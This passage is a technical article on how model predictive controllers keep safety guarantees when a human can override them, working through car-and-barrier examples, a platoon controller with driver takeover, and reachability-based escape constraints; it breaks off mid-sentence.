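# Safety Guarantees for Planning Agents That a Human Can Override

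## How a planning controller stays safe, and how an override can break the proof

Model predictive control (MPC), or receding-horizon control, is a method for running a machine or process that has to stay within limits. At every step, a computer plans the best sequence of actions over a fixed period ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the state the machine has reached. MPC's applications include oil refineries, autonomous vehicles, robotics and supply chains (Parsi, Bartos and colleagues, 2023, *Once upon a time step*).

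Engineers value the method partly because they can prove in advance, under stated conditions, that the controller will always find another safe plan and so will never break a limit. The standard proof assumes that the machine carries out the action the controller chose. A human override makes that assumption false. When a driver presses the accelerator or a plant operator sets a valve by hand, the human's action replaces the planned one. Overrides are ordinary practice in industry, and *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017) treats the operator's ability to take over as mandatory in any industrial control system.

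### The planning problem

As an example, a controller drives a car along a straight road toward a barrier. The car's *state* is its distance to the barrier and its speed. Its *action* is the acceleration the controller commands, which is negative when the car brakes. A *model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. The *constraints* rule out some states and actions. The car must not pass the barrier, and its brakes cannot slow it by more than, say, 6 m/s². The *horizon* is how far ahead the controller plans.

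At time $k$ the controller measures the state $x(k)$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)+V_f(x_N)$$

subject to

$$x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\in X,\qquad u_i\in U,\qquad x_N\in X_f .$$

The $u_i$ are the actions to choose, one for each of the $N$ steps of the horizon, and the $x_i$ are the states that follow from them according to the model $f$. The function $\ell$ penalizes each step, for instance for using fuel or straying from a desired speed, and $V_f$ penalizes the state in which the plan ends. $X$ contains the acceptable states and $U$ the actions the machine can perform. $X_f$ is the *terminal set*, the states in which a plan must end because a known fallback is safe from there. For the car, it could contain every state in which the car is stopped in front of the barrier.

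A plan is *feasible* if it meets all the conditions in the second line. The controller finds the feasible plan with the lowest objective value, applies its first action and discards the rest. At the next step, it measures the state and solves the problem again.

The terminal set is needed because the controller checks constraints only over a finite horizon. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the barrier is 25 m away, and the controller looks only one second ahead. A plan to hold that speed covers 20 m and breaks no constraint within the second. But the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so it can no longer stop before the barrier. If every plan has to end at a standstill, the controller cannot get into such a position. This requires a longer horizon. Braking from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds, so a controller that plans over less time has no feasible plan at this speed, however far away the barrier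 is.

### Why a feasible plan always exists

The central guarantee of MPC is *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a plan that satisfies all constraints exists now, one will exist at every later step. The usual way to prove this is to shift the old plan forward by one step.

The proof starts from the plan $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ that the controller found at time $k$ and the states $x_0^*,\dots,x_N^*$ that it predicted. It also uses a fallback action $\kappa(x)$ that comes with the terminal set $X_f$. The car's fallback is to keep the brakes on. From any state $x$ in $X_f$, the machine can perform $\kappa(x)$, and the next state is again in $X_f$. All of $X_f$ lies inside $X$.

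1. The controller applies $u_0^*$. If the model is right, the machine arrives where the plan predicted: $x(k+1)=f(x(k),u_0^*)=x_1^*$.
2. Drop $u_0^*$ from the old plan. The remaining $N-1$ actions start from $x_1^*$, which is where the machine now is. They satisfied the constraints when the controller first planned them, and they still do.
3. The remaining actions end at $x_N^*$, which lies in the terminal set. Append the fallback $\kappa(x_N^*)$. The last state of the new plan is then in the terminal set too.

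The sequence $u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*,\kappa(x_N^*)$ is therefore a feasible plan at time $k+1$, and the same argument applies at every later step. The proof depends only on a feasible plan existing at each step, so the controller does not have to use this one and will usually find another with a lower objective value.

*Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (Talaei, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2026) writes out the argument for a controller that sets isolation rates across connected regions during an epidemic, and simulates it on 14 Massachusetts counties. The main constraint is that infections must decay at a chosen rate. The fallback is maximum isolation everywhere. The terminal set contains the states in which so few people remain susceptible that maximum isolation achieves the chosen rate even when transmission is highest. The paper lists the first step of the proof as a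 separate assumption, that the model and the forecast of transmission match reality without error.

Recursive feasibility also ensures safety. Parsi and colleagues prove that a controller never violates its constraints if it starts with a feasible plan and can find another at every later step. This is because every action it applies is the first action of a plan that satisfies those constraints.

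Every state with a feasible plan thus belongs to the *safe set*, the states from which the controller can keep every constraint satisfied forever. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on computing such sets for robot arms, calls the largest one the "viability kernel". It contains every starting state in $X$ from which some endless sequence of possible actions keeps all later states in $X$. A controller may have feasible plans from only part of this kernel, as in the example of the car with too short a horizon. Lengthening the horizon never shrinks that part if the terminal set meets the standard conditions.

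### What a human action does to the proof

If a human action $h$ replaces $u_0^*$, the machine arrives at $f(x(k),h)$, which generally differs from $x_1^*$, so the equation in the first step of the proof fails. The leftover actions then start from a state they were not checked for, and they might not end in the terminal set.

A brief override is enough to cause this failure in the car. At 20 m/s and 34 m from the barrier, the controller has a feasible plan, which is to brake fully at once. Instead, the driver accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second and then returns control. The car is now 23.6 m from the barrier at 21.5 m/s and needs 38.5 m to stop. No feasible plan exists, so the optimisation returns no action unless the designer has provided a fallback.

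An override weakens the safety guarantee more than a bad forecast does. Talaei and colleagues stress that forecast errors may make later plans infeasible but never make the current step unsafe, because its safety depends only on the current measurements and the action applied. When someone else picks that action, the current step is no longer guaranteed to be safe either.

Many overrides are still harmless. If the barrier had been 200 m away, many feasible plans could have started with half a second of acceleration. Parsi and colleagues define the set of all first actions that begin some feasible plan. They call a controller *strongly* recursively feasible if every action in this set, not only the optimal one, leads to a state with a feasible plan. They study computers that stop searching before they reach the optimum, but the proof doesn't depend on who picks the action, so such a controller's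 guarantee also holds when a human picks any action in the set.

The trouble is that the set changes with the state and the human cannot see it. A designer who wants a guarantee in advance has to fix a *permitted override set* $H$, the human actions that the guarantee assumes possible, and then show that none of them does harm. The repaired condition is

$$f(x,h)\in S\qquad\text{for every } x\in S \text{ and every } h\in H,$$

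where $S$ is a safe set from which the controller always has a feasible plan. If $S$ leaves out some of the states with feasible plans, the controller must also choose its own actions so that the machine stays in $S$. The induction then works again, whoever acts: the next state lies in $S$, and a feasible plan exists there. An ordinary safe set needs one good action in each state. Under the override condition every permitted action has to be good.

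Robust MPC, the branch of the field that deals with disturbances such as gusts of wind, needs some care if the human is to be treated as one more disturbance. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden, 2018) studies a controller that includes a forecast of an outside input in its model. The forecast alone does not preserve the proof, because a terminal set in which the controller could otherwise remain forever may lose that property even when the disturbance is constant. Moving the terminal set to suit the forecast, and limiting how much the forecast may change from one step to the next, restores the guarantee. A driver who suddenly brakes could easily exceed that limit. A full override is also a larger disturbance than wind, because it takes away the steering that the controller would use to correct for it.

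### When the human takes only part of the control

Sometimes the controller keeps some of its inputs during an override. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* describes two ways for an operator to step in. In the milder one, the operator fixes a target value, and the controller solves its usual problem with that value held constant. In the other, the operator drives an actuator directly, so the controller loses that input, which becomes an outside signal, and the designer has to model the operator as an additional subsystem. According to the paper, some of these arrangements may threaten stability, so the designer has to check and tune the system again for each.

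*Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) names the sets involved. A set is *viable* if some control can keep the state inside it when nobody interferes, and *discriminating* if the control can do so even against the worst behaviour of a second input. A set is *invariant* if the state stays inside it with no control at all. A partial override requires a discriminating set, with the human as the second input, while a full override that may last indefinitely requires an invariant set.

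Overriding only some of the inputs can leave the proof intact. Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control*, let a learned policy decide when a Formula 1 car makes its pit stops, while MPC manages the car's energy. Their proof of recursive feasibility holds even if the policy is poor, provided that for every decision it could make, some setting of the remaining inputs keeps the state within its constraints, and the terminal set works for every decision too. A human strategist could therefore replace the policy without changing the proof. They note that the assumption fails if a decision disables an actuator needed to satisfy the constraints.

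### How long the override lasts

Under the repaired condition, the state is still in $S$ after one permitted action, so the condition applies again and the human may keep taking permitted actions indefinitely. Often the designer doesn't need that much freedom for the human, and it isn't physically possible to provide it.

If an override lasts at most $m$ steps, a weaker requirement will do. Start with $S_0=S$ and define

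$$S_{j+1}=\{x\in S:\ f(x,h)\in S_j\ \text{for every } h\in H\}.$$

From a state in $S_m$, the human can take any $m$ permitted actions in a row and the machine will still be in $S$ at handback, when the controller regains control. As $m$ increases, $S_m$ shrinks or stays the same. The controller has to keep the machine inside $S_m$ whenever an override might begin, so the possibility of an override restricts what the controller can do even when nobody intervenes.

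Limiting the length of an override does little if the human can let go for an instant and start again, so the designer also needs a recovery period. Work on cyber-attacks combines the two, and it is relevant here because a worst-case proof treats an operator the same way as an attacker. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2018) considers a machine that reloads a trusted copy of its software at intervals, in case an attacker has altered it without anyone noticing. The paper calculates how long the machine can run between reloads before it could leave the region from which a trusted safety controller can rescue it, and how long the rescue may take. Normal operation resumes only after the rescue. The paper illustrates the method with a simulated quadrotor. In the related *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018),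 the period of "uncertain control" includes the reload itself, because no controller is running while it happens.

### A car in front of a barrier

These conditions determine how much distance the car needs before the barrier. At $v=20$ m/s, with braking of $b=6$ m/s² and no override, it needs $v^2/2b=33.3$ m.

Now allow an operator to accelerate at up to $a=3$ m/s² for at most $T$ seconds, after which the controller brakes fully. Acceleration at the maximum rate throughout is the worst case, because it leaves the car both closer and faster than any other permitted behaviour. The distance needed is

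$$d(T)=vT+\tfrac12 aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered during the override, and the last is the braking distance from the speed at handback. The formula comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which uses it for the gap that one car should keep behind another. In that model $T$ is a response time, and the car in front may be moving, so a barrier is a car in front with speed zero. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the same model, treats the following car's behaviour during the response time as arbitrary within physical and legal limits, which also describes an override fairly well.

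| Longest override | Ground covered during it | Speed at handback | Braking distance | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.4 m | 21.5 m/s | 38.5 m | 48.9 m |
| 1 s | 21.5 m | 23 m/s | 44.1 m | 65.6 m |
| 2 s | 46 m | 26 m/s | 56.3 m | 102.3 m |
| 5 s | 137.5 m | 35 m/s | 102.1 m | 239.6 m |

With these numbers the formula simplifies to $d(T)=33.3+30T+2.25T^2$. The margin grows without bound as $T$ grows, so no finite margin is enough for an override with no time limit. If the operator never exceeds 30 m/s, the margin grows only linearly after 3.3 seconds, but every further second still adds 30 m, and a one-minute override would require nearly 1.9 km. Even an operator who never touches the accelerator eventually reaches the barrier. Limits on speed and acceleration alone therefore cannot protect the car that the human is driving. They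 can still help protect others, and the platoon controller in *Centralized Model Predictive Control with Human-Driver Interaction for Platooning* (Kennedy, Heinovski and colleagues, 2022) assumes little more than these limits about a driver who takes over.

To protect the overridden car itself, the designer needs either a time limit or a set of permitted actions that shrinks as the car nears the barrier, until only braking is left. The second option assumes that the human brakes in time, unless a safety filter enforces the set by replacing unsafe commands.

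The guarantee depends on the choice of $H$ as much as on the algebra. If the car keeps 102.3 m in reserve for a two-second override and the operator accelerates at 5 m/s² instead of the assumed 3 m/s², it hits the barrier at about 16 m/s despite full braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own model, where the proof no longer holds and an accident may follow if another car brakes harder than the assumed maximum. Assuming more extreme behavior makes the guarantee hold more often, but it also makes the car so defensive that traffic cannot flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

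The example also shows why recovery needs separate treatment. A car that starts with 102.3 m and undergoes the worst permitted override stops at the barrier. The guarantee has held, but a second override of any length would push the car into the barrier. To tolerate another two-second override from a standstill, the car would need 9 m of clear road, which it can get only by reversing.

### Three questions for every override

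Staying safe during an override does not guarantee safety after it, or vice versa. In the epidemic model of Talaei and colleagues, whether the epidemic is in the terminal set depends only on how many people are still susceptible, which never rises under any policy. Suppose that a government overrides the controller and lifts isolation once the epidemic is in the terminal set. The epidemic stays in the set, so the controller will have a feasible plan at handback, but infections may grow in the meantime, which the constraint was meant to prevent. In the car example, a driver who hands back control at 20 m/s with 10 m to go has broken no constraint yet, but the controller cannot avoid the crash.

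A guarantee for any planning agent that a human can override therefore has to answer three questions:

- **What must the human do, or refrain from doing, for the proof to hold?** The answer may limit the size of the human's actions, their duration, how soon one override can follow another, or how the human responds to danger.
- **Which constraints hold during the override, and for whom?** A proof may cover the vehicles around the overridden one and leave out its own driver.
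- **What holds after handback?** The controller needs a feasible plan from the state in which the human leaves the machine. A shutdown, which stops the agent and does not give control back, has no handback, and the state in which the agent stops has to be safe without any further action from it.

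## A platoon of cars when one driver takes over

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control and share their positions, speeds and accelerations by radio. Short gaps fit more cars onto a road and save energy, but they leave little time to react when one driver suddenly brakes.

Kennedy and colleagues designed an MPC controller that uses one central optimisation to drive every car in a platoon and keeps working when a driver temporarily takes over. To their knowledge, no earlier platoon controller included human-driven cars. The controller should keep safe distances for the cars it still drives, whatever the human does within the speed limit and the car's physical limits.

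### How one controller drives five cars

The model describes car $i$ by the position $p$ of its front bumper, its speed $v$ and its acceleration $a$. Ten times a second, the controller sends each car a command $u$, the acceleration it wants. The engine and brakes follow with a lag $\tau$:

$$\dot p=v,\qquad \dot v=a,\qquad \dot a=\frac{u-a}{\tau}.$$

After $\tau$ seconds, the acceleration has moved about 63% of the way to the command. The lags differ from car to car.

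The occupants of each car choose how closely it follows the one ahead. They set a standstill distance $r_i$ and a headway time $h_i$, and the controller aims for a distance of

$$\bar d^{(i)}=l_{i-1}+r_i+h_i\,v^{(i)}$$

between the two front bumpers, where $l_{i-1}$ is the length of the car ahead. Six constraints apply to all cars at every step of the horizon:

| | Condition | Purpose | Value in the simulation |
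|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | $p^{(i-1)}-p^{(i)}\ge d_{\min}$ | No car hits the one ahead | 2 m |
| C2 | $p^{(i-1)}-p^{(i)}\le d_{\max}$ | Neighbours stay in radio contact | 70 m |
| C3 | $v^{(i)}\ge v_{\min}$ | No car reverses | 0 m/s |
| C4 | $v^{(i)}\le v_{\max}$ | Cars obey the speed limit | 27.8 m/s |
| C5 | $a^{(i)}\ge a_{\min}$ | Braking stays within the brakes' capacity | −6 m/s² |
| C6 | $a^{(i)}\le a_{\max}$ | Acceleration stays within the engine's capacity | 3 m/s² |

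Five cars give 28 inequalities per step, or 420 over a horizon of 15 steps.

The objective penalises large changes of command and departures from the target distances and from each car's reference position, speed and acceleration. The penalty on absolute position keeps longer platoons from taking longer to settle. A final term adds the penalty that would accumulate if the platoon continued indefinitely from its state at the end of the horizon with no constraints. The target distances appear only in the objective, so the controller can depart from them to better meet its other aims.

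### What changes when a driver takes over

The controller optimises changes of command, and a switch decides whose change reaches each car:

$$U_k=U_{k-1}+\alpha_k\,\Delta U_k+(I-\alpha_k)\,\Delta\mathcal U_k .$$

$U_k$ lists the commands to all cars at time $k$. $\Delta U_k$ lists the controller's changes to these commands, and $\Delta\mathcal U_k$ lists the human's changes. The matrix $\alpha_k$ has a one on its diagonal for each car the controller drives and a zero for each car a human drives. If the driver of car 3 takes over, the diagonal is $(1,1,0,1,1)$. Car 3 stays in the model, so its distances to cars 2 and 4 are still constrained, but the controller can affect those distances only by moving the other cars. The controller plans as if the override will last for the whole horizon.

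The reference also has to change during an override. Normally it is a ramp that takes the platoon to its target speed over 40 seconds, with each car at its target distance. During an override, the controller restarts the ramp at every step from the human-driven car's current position and speed. If that car is standing still, the reference speed climbs by only about 1 m/s within the 1.5-second horizon, so the other cars stop too. Kennedy and colleagues chose this behaviour because they want the platoon to stay together and to brake when one driver makes an emergency stop, whereas some other designs let platoons split.

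To plan for the other cars, the controller needs to know where car 3 is going. A second, smaller optimisation predicts this by finding the smallest changes of input that keep the car within the speed and acceleration limits:

$$\min_{\Delta\hat{\mathcal U}}\ \sum_{j} r_\Delta\,(\Delta\hat{\mathfrak u}_j)^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad v_{\min}\le v_j\le v_{\max},\quad a_{\min}\le a_j\le a_{\max}.$$

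The weight $r_\Delta$ is a positive constant. If the driver can hold the current input for the whole horizon without breaking a limit, the best change is zero, so the predicted input stays the same. For example, a driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s would reach 24.5 m/s after 1.5 seconds, which is below the 27.8 m/s limit, so the predicted input doesn't change. From 26 m/s, the same input would break the limit, so the predicted acceleration decreases.

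The prediction assumes nothing about the driver's destination, mood or preferred gap. It also doesn't account for the other cars, so the predicted driver may not brake for car 2.

### The simulated emergency stop

Kennedy and colleagues tested the controller in one main simulation of five cars, each 2.5 m long, with a target speed of 100 km/h (27.78 m/s). At that speed, the target distances between front bumpers are 19.6, 13.1, 18.8 and 20.6 m. The last distance fits a headway of 0.4 seconds for car 5, but the paper lists the setting as 1.4 seconds, which would give 48.4 m.

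At 100 seconds the driver of car 3 brakes to a stop. The controller responds within one sample, a tenth of a second, and stops the other four cars without violating a distance constraint. At 150 seconds the driver speeds up to 11 m/s, and the platoon matches that speed. The driver hands back control at 250 seconds, and the platoon accelerates smoothly to 100 km/h. At 320 seconds the occupants choose longer headways, which increase the distances between cars to between 55 and 65 m.

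A comparison run of the same scenario used an older platoon controller by Jovanović and Bamieh, which applies a fixed formula and has no constraints. Cars 4 and 5 crashed at 25.4 seconds, and car 5's speed ranged from −7 to 55 m/s. The result shows the value of constraints but is not evidence about overrides, because the crash happened almost 75 seconds before the human touched the brake.

The paper supports the driver model with two brief remarks about the emergency stop. A fixed-formula controller that ignored the human would command cars 4 and 5 to drive through car 3. An MPC controller without the driver model would have no feasible plan. Both are plausible, but the paper reports no measurements for either controller.

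The handback in the simulation was also easy, because Car 3 was moving at a steady 11 m/s, the others had matched that speed for some time, and the distances were close to their targets. Kennedy and colleagues do not restrict the state in which a driver may return control.

### What the constraints leave open

The collision constraint C1 does not rule out a collision. It requires 2 m between front bumpers, but the car ahead is 2.5 m long, so car 4 could overlap car 3 by half a metre and still satisfy it. The simulated cars have a target distance of at least 7.5 m between front bumpers at a standstill, so the error probably did not matter in that run. A correct limit would be the length of the car ahead plus a margin. The paper also dates the crash in the comparison to the moment when the distance between front bumpers becomes negative, but the cars would have touched earlier, when it fell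 to 2.5 m.

A more basic problem is that the controller's horizon is only 1.5 seconds, while a car at 27.78 m/s needs 4.6 seconds to stop at 6 m/s², even with no lag. With its lag of 0.6 seconds, car 4 would still be travelling at 22 m/s after braking fully for the whole horizon. As with the car and the barrier, a plan can satisfy every constraint within the horizon and still leave car 4 unable to stop in time.

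A terminal set would forbid such plans. Kennedy and colleagues use only the final penalty, which discourages a bad ending but still allows it, and they do not prove recursive feasibility. In practice the objective slows car 4 long before it is in danger, because it penalises both a difference in speed from car 3 and a shrinking distance between them. The platoon's safety therefore depends on how the objective is tuned as well as on the constraints.

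Kennedy and colleagues warn that large increases in all the penalty weights can make the optimisation infeasible. The weights do not appear in the constraints, so they cannot remove a feasible plan from a given state. Unless the solver had numerical trouble, the larger weights must have led the platoon into states with no feasible plan. A recursively feasible controller never reaches such states, so the warning also suggests that this controller is not recursively feasible.

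The driver prediction is a best guess, not a worst case. If the driver of car 3 is cruising, the controller plans for car 3 to keep cruising and does not check whether car 4 could stop if car 3 braked hard in the next instant. The next section describes a separate approach that plans for the worst that other drivers may do.

There are also two smaller gaps. First, the switch matrix could represent several human-driven cars at once, but the procedure for resetting the reference identifies only one, and two or three drivers may well brake together in a real emergency. Second, the vehicle model includes normally distributed noise, which has no upper bound, so even a correct constraint could not hold with certainty.

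### How much road the following car needs

The emergency stop worked because the cars had enough road between them. The vehicle model gives the amount. If a car travels at speed $v$, waits $\delta$ seconds, and then receives a constant command to brake at $b$, it stops after approximately

$$D=v\delta+v\tau-\tfrac12 b\tau^2+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The first term is the distance covered before the command arrives. The next two account for the lag, and the last is the ordinary braking distance.

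Car 3 has a lag of 0.3 seconds, and its driver brakes without delay. Braking at 6 m/s², it stops after 72.4 m. Car 4 has a lag of 0.6 seconds and receives its command one sample later, so it needs 82.7 m, which is 10.3 m more. The front bumpers were 18.8 m apart, and the body of car 3 took up 2.5 m of that, so the gap between the cars shrinks from 16.3 m to 6 m.

If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, while the controller keeps to its limit of 6 m/s², car 3 stops after 56.2 m. Car 4 needs a gap of 26.5 m to avoid a collision but has only 16.3 m. It hits car 3 about 3.5 seconds after the driver first brakes, with a speed difference of 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

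The outcome depends on which driver takes over. This table applies the same calculation to each pair of neighbours at 100 km/h, with the following car always braking at 6 m/s²:

| Human drives | Car behind | Clear road between them | Needed if the human brakes at 6 m/s² | Needed if the human brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Car 2 | 17.1 m | none | 11.4 m |
| Car 2 | Car 3 | 10.6 m | 5.4 m | 21.5 m |
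| Car 3 | Car 4 | 16.3 m | 10.3 m | 26.5 m |
| Car 4 | Car 5 | 18.1 m | none | 14.3 m |

With these settings, no permitted braking causes a collision, because the gaps the occupants chose leave enough room. The controller never checks that they do. If the occupants of car 4 had picked the same settings as those of car 3, 5 m at standstill and a headway of 0.2 seconds, they would have had 10.6 m of clear road and needed 10.3 m. With a headway of 0.1 seconds, which none of the six constraints rules out, they would have had 7.8 m and crashed.

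The calculation assumes that the controller never commands braking harder than 6 m/s². C5 limits only the resulting acceleration, so in the model the controller could briefly command harder braking to overcome the lag, and car 4 would then need less road. Whether real brakes would respond this way depends on what the lag represents.

Car 4 would touch car 3 if the driver braked at about 6.6 m/s², only 10% above the assumed maximum of 6 m/s². Kennedy and colleagues based that maximum on an average car's performance and passengers' comfort. Comfort is a sensible reason to limit the controller's braking, but a frightened driver has no reason to brake comfortably. The assumed maximum is also below what many countries require of a new car's brakes. UN Regulation 13-H, under which they approve passenger cars, requires a mean deceleration of at least 6.43 m/s² in a test from 100 km/h.

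The danger comes more from the difference between the two limits than from hard braking itself. If car 4 could also brake at 8 m/s², it would again need only about 10 m. A designer could therefore keep a gentle limit for normal driving and allow full braking when a human takes over. A mixed platoon would still have a problem, because a lorry may follow a car with much better brakes.

Even a driver who respects every limit can leave the controller without a plan. After 320 seconds in the simulation, car 5 follows car 4 at 65.1 m, and C2 allows at most 70 m. If the driver of car 5 then brakes at 6 m/s², car 4 has to stop as well, but its lag is longer and its command arrives later. It rolls 7.7 m further than car 5, and the distance grows to 72.8 m. This does not cause a crash, because C2 protects only the radio link. But the optimisation treats C2 as strictly as C1 and would return no action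 for any of the cars. The simulation did not include this case, because the human handed back control before the distances widened.

### Drivers who speed, and the car ahead

C4 limits the human's speed as well as the controller's, and the platoon's target speed is only 0.02 m/s below that limit. So at 100 km/h, the human can barely accelerate in the model.

If the driver of car 3 reaches 105 km/h, the method fails at two points. The prediction has to bring the car back under 100 km/h within one sample, which would take a deceleration of more than 13 m/s². C5 allows only 6 m/s², so the prediction has no solution. The main optimisation has the same speed constraint for car 3 and cannot satisfy it because it does not control that car. Kennedy and colleagues concede that a driver who violates the limits could make the platoon controller infeasible, and their algorithm includes no fallback for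 this. A designer could remove some of the problem by dropping the speed and acceleration constraints for the human-driven car and predicting its motion from what the driver actually does.

Car 2 would then still need protection from a human behind it, and the controller can only move car 2 forward. This can work at low speed. If the platoon is travelling at 11 m/s and the driver of car 3 accelerates at 3 m/s², car 2 can respond just as fast because its shorter lag makes up for the one-sample delay. Car 1 must also speed up. The model includes no traffic in front of car 1, so the method protects car 2 only if the road ahead is empty.

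At 100 km/h, car 2 cannot speed up, because the controller may not exceed the speed limit. If the driver of car 3 accelerates to 110 km/h and holds that speed, car 3 covers the 10.6 m of clear road to car 2 in less than five seconds. To avoid a collision, the driver would have to notice and brake, which the driver model does not assume.

Speeding is common enough to matter for a platoon. In 2024, 44% of car drivers on British motorways exceeded the limit in free-flowing traffic, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. The share was 43% on roads with a 30 mph limit and 9% on single carriageways under the national limit. The department takes these measurements away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, so they show the speeds drivers choose when little holds them back, not speeds across the whole network. A platoon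 on an open highway drives in similar conditions.

American figures show a similar tendency. In a survey reported in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73% of respondents said they speed on main highways at least some of the time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Speeding, 2024 Data* (2026) reports 11,288 deaths in speeding-related crashes in 2024, 29% of all traffic deaths that year.

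These numbers cover drivers in general, and drivers who take over from a platoon controller may behave differently. Someone who takes over because the gap feels too short will probably slow down. But a guarantee that applies only up to the speed limit excludes a large share of ordinary motorway driving. If the platoon is already travelling at the limit, a driver who speeds up even slightly is no longer covered.

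### Sharing control during a takeover

Later work on platoon takeover replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. A driver who needs to leave the motorway, for instance, receives a growing share of control, and the car's acceleration combines the driver's input with the machine's. The design treats the two as players in a leader-follower game. The MPC problem's model of the car includes a formula for how the driver responds to the machine's input, so the controller can choose inputs that lead the driver toward a smooth response. It estimates each driver's style from observed behaviour, with an accuracy of 91.6% in simulation.

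The main criterion in the simulations was *string stability*, which means a disturbance shrinks as it passes down the line of cars. (Kennedy and colleagues observed this in a simulated disturbance to car 1, but did not prove it for their controller.) With two automated cars, the platoon remained string stable as long as the human's share stayed below 45.1%. With ten cars, the limit fell to 28.6%. The designers recommend platoons of fewer than six cars and a human share below 40%.

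When the human's share of control was below 40%, the cars also kept a safe gap when a human-driven vehicle in front of the platoon braked hard. When humans had most of the control, collisions occurred. A full takeover must pass 40%, so the car first needs a wider gap to give the driver time to react. Extending the transfer from 5 to 30 seconds modestly increased the time the platoon needed to settle, from 28.1 to 36.5 seconds.

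Shared control reduces the human's influence, which makes that influence easier to plan for but also weakens the driver's braking. A driver with a 40% share who demands 8 m/s² contributes 3.2 m/s², and any further braking depends on the machine. If the driver has seen an obstacle that the sensors missed, the machine has no input that would make it brake too. The designers tested only takeovers that the automation initiates and explicitly left driver-initiated takeovers to future work. The emergency braking that Kennedy and colleagues simulated is driver-initiated.

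## Keeping an escape manoeuvre available whatever other drivers do

The platoon controller plans around one prediction of what the human driver will do. Several designs for automated cars instead plan for everything another road user might do within stated limits, and some come with the proof of recursive feasibility that the platoon controller lacks. In these designs the human drives a different car or crosses the road on foot, so the controller keeps control of its own brakes and steering. An override takes that control away, so the guarantees do not cover it, but a change to one of the designs produces a condition that does.

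### Working backwards from a collision

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) built a controller for "traffic weaving", in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance, as they might near a motorway exit.

One way to plan for every human action, called *forward reachability*, is to calculate everywhere the other car could be at each future moment and stay out of that region. The region soon grows so large that the automated car has little room left. The calculation also doesn't account for the automated car's ability to react, such as by swerving if the other car swerves.

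Leung and colleagues use *backward reachability*. They start from the states in which the two cars overlap and find every earlier state from which the other driver could force an overlap, whatever the automated car does. From any state outside this unsafe set, the automated car can escape even if the other driver is trying to crash. These safe states form a discriminating set, with the human as the second input.

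The calculation also gives each state $x$ a value $V(x)$, which is roughly the gap in metres that would remain if the human did everything possible to collide and the automated car did everything possible to avoid it. At zero or below, the state is unsafe. When $V$ falls to 5 cm or less, the MPC controller may choose only from the actions

$$\mathcal U_R(x)=\{u_R:\ \min_{u_H}\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\ge 0\}.$$

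Here $u_R$ is the automated car's steering and its driving or braking force, $u_H$ is the human's action, and $f$ is the rate at which the state changes. The condition requires that $V$ not fall even if the human takes the worst possible action. Several actions often satisfy it, so the controller can pick the one that best follows its planned path. Earlier designs switched to the single most evasive action.

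The state has seven variables, and calculating $V$ on a grid of about ten million points took around 70 hours. The car stores the result and looks it up 100 times a second.

The guarantee assumes that both cars have the same limits on power, steering and grip. If the human's car were faster, it could eventually catch the automated car even from far away, and the unsafe set might grow without bound. The guarantee would then hold only for a limited time.

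### The escape constraint on a real car

Leung and colleagues tested the controller on X1, a full-size research car with electronic steering, at about 8 m/s. Instead of a full-size car, the human drove either a virtual car with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale model that X1 tracked by lidar at about 4 m/s. The human swerved blindly toward X1. The controller was almost as safe as one that switches to the most evasive action, and almost as smooth as plain MPC, which did not react to the swerve.

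In a simulation, a controller that used a single prediction, that the other car would keep its speed and heading, crashed when that car curved into its lane. The controller with the escape constraint avoided the collision.

But the guarantee did not hold strictly. Leung and colleagues report that $V$ fell below zero in all cases, so for a moment a sufficiently hostile driver could have forced a crash. In one run, $V$ dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. They attribute this to their model of their own car, X1, which lets the steering jump to any angle at once, while the real car needs about two seconds to turn it from one limit to the other. The controller also penalises breaking the escape condition heavily rather than forbidding it, so that the optimisation always returns an action.

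A larger buffer would not solve the problem. A buffer above 0.5 m might give the steering time to respond, but $V$ is already about 0.5 when the cars start side by side, so the controller would treat the starting position as an emergency and could not swap lanes even with a cooperative driver. Even with the 5 cm buffer, a human could make X1 swerve by driving slightly off-centre in their own lane.

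An escape from one danger can also lead into another. In some faster trials X1 swerved right out of its lane, so Leung and colleagues added a constraint for a wall at the roadside. They calculated the constraints for the wall and the other car separately because calculating them jointly would have taken too much computing power. X1 can therefore be in a state where one manoeuvre avoids the other car and another avoids the wall, but no single manoeuvre avoids both.

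### Danger zones that may only shrink

Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments*, put the guarantee into the MPC problem itself. They separate constraints that the designer knows in advance, such as the brakes' capacity, from those that emerge on the road, such as where pedestrians will be. Let $g_{n|k}(x,u)\le 0$ be the collision constraint for a future time $n$, as the car predicts it at time $k$. The central assumption is

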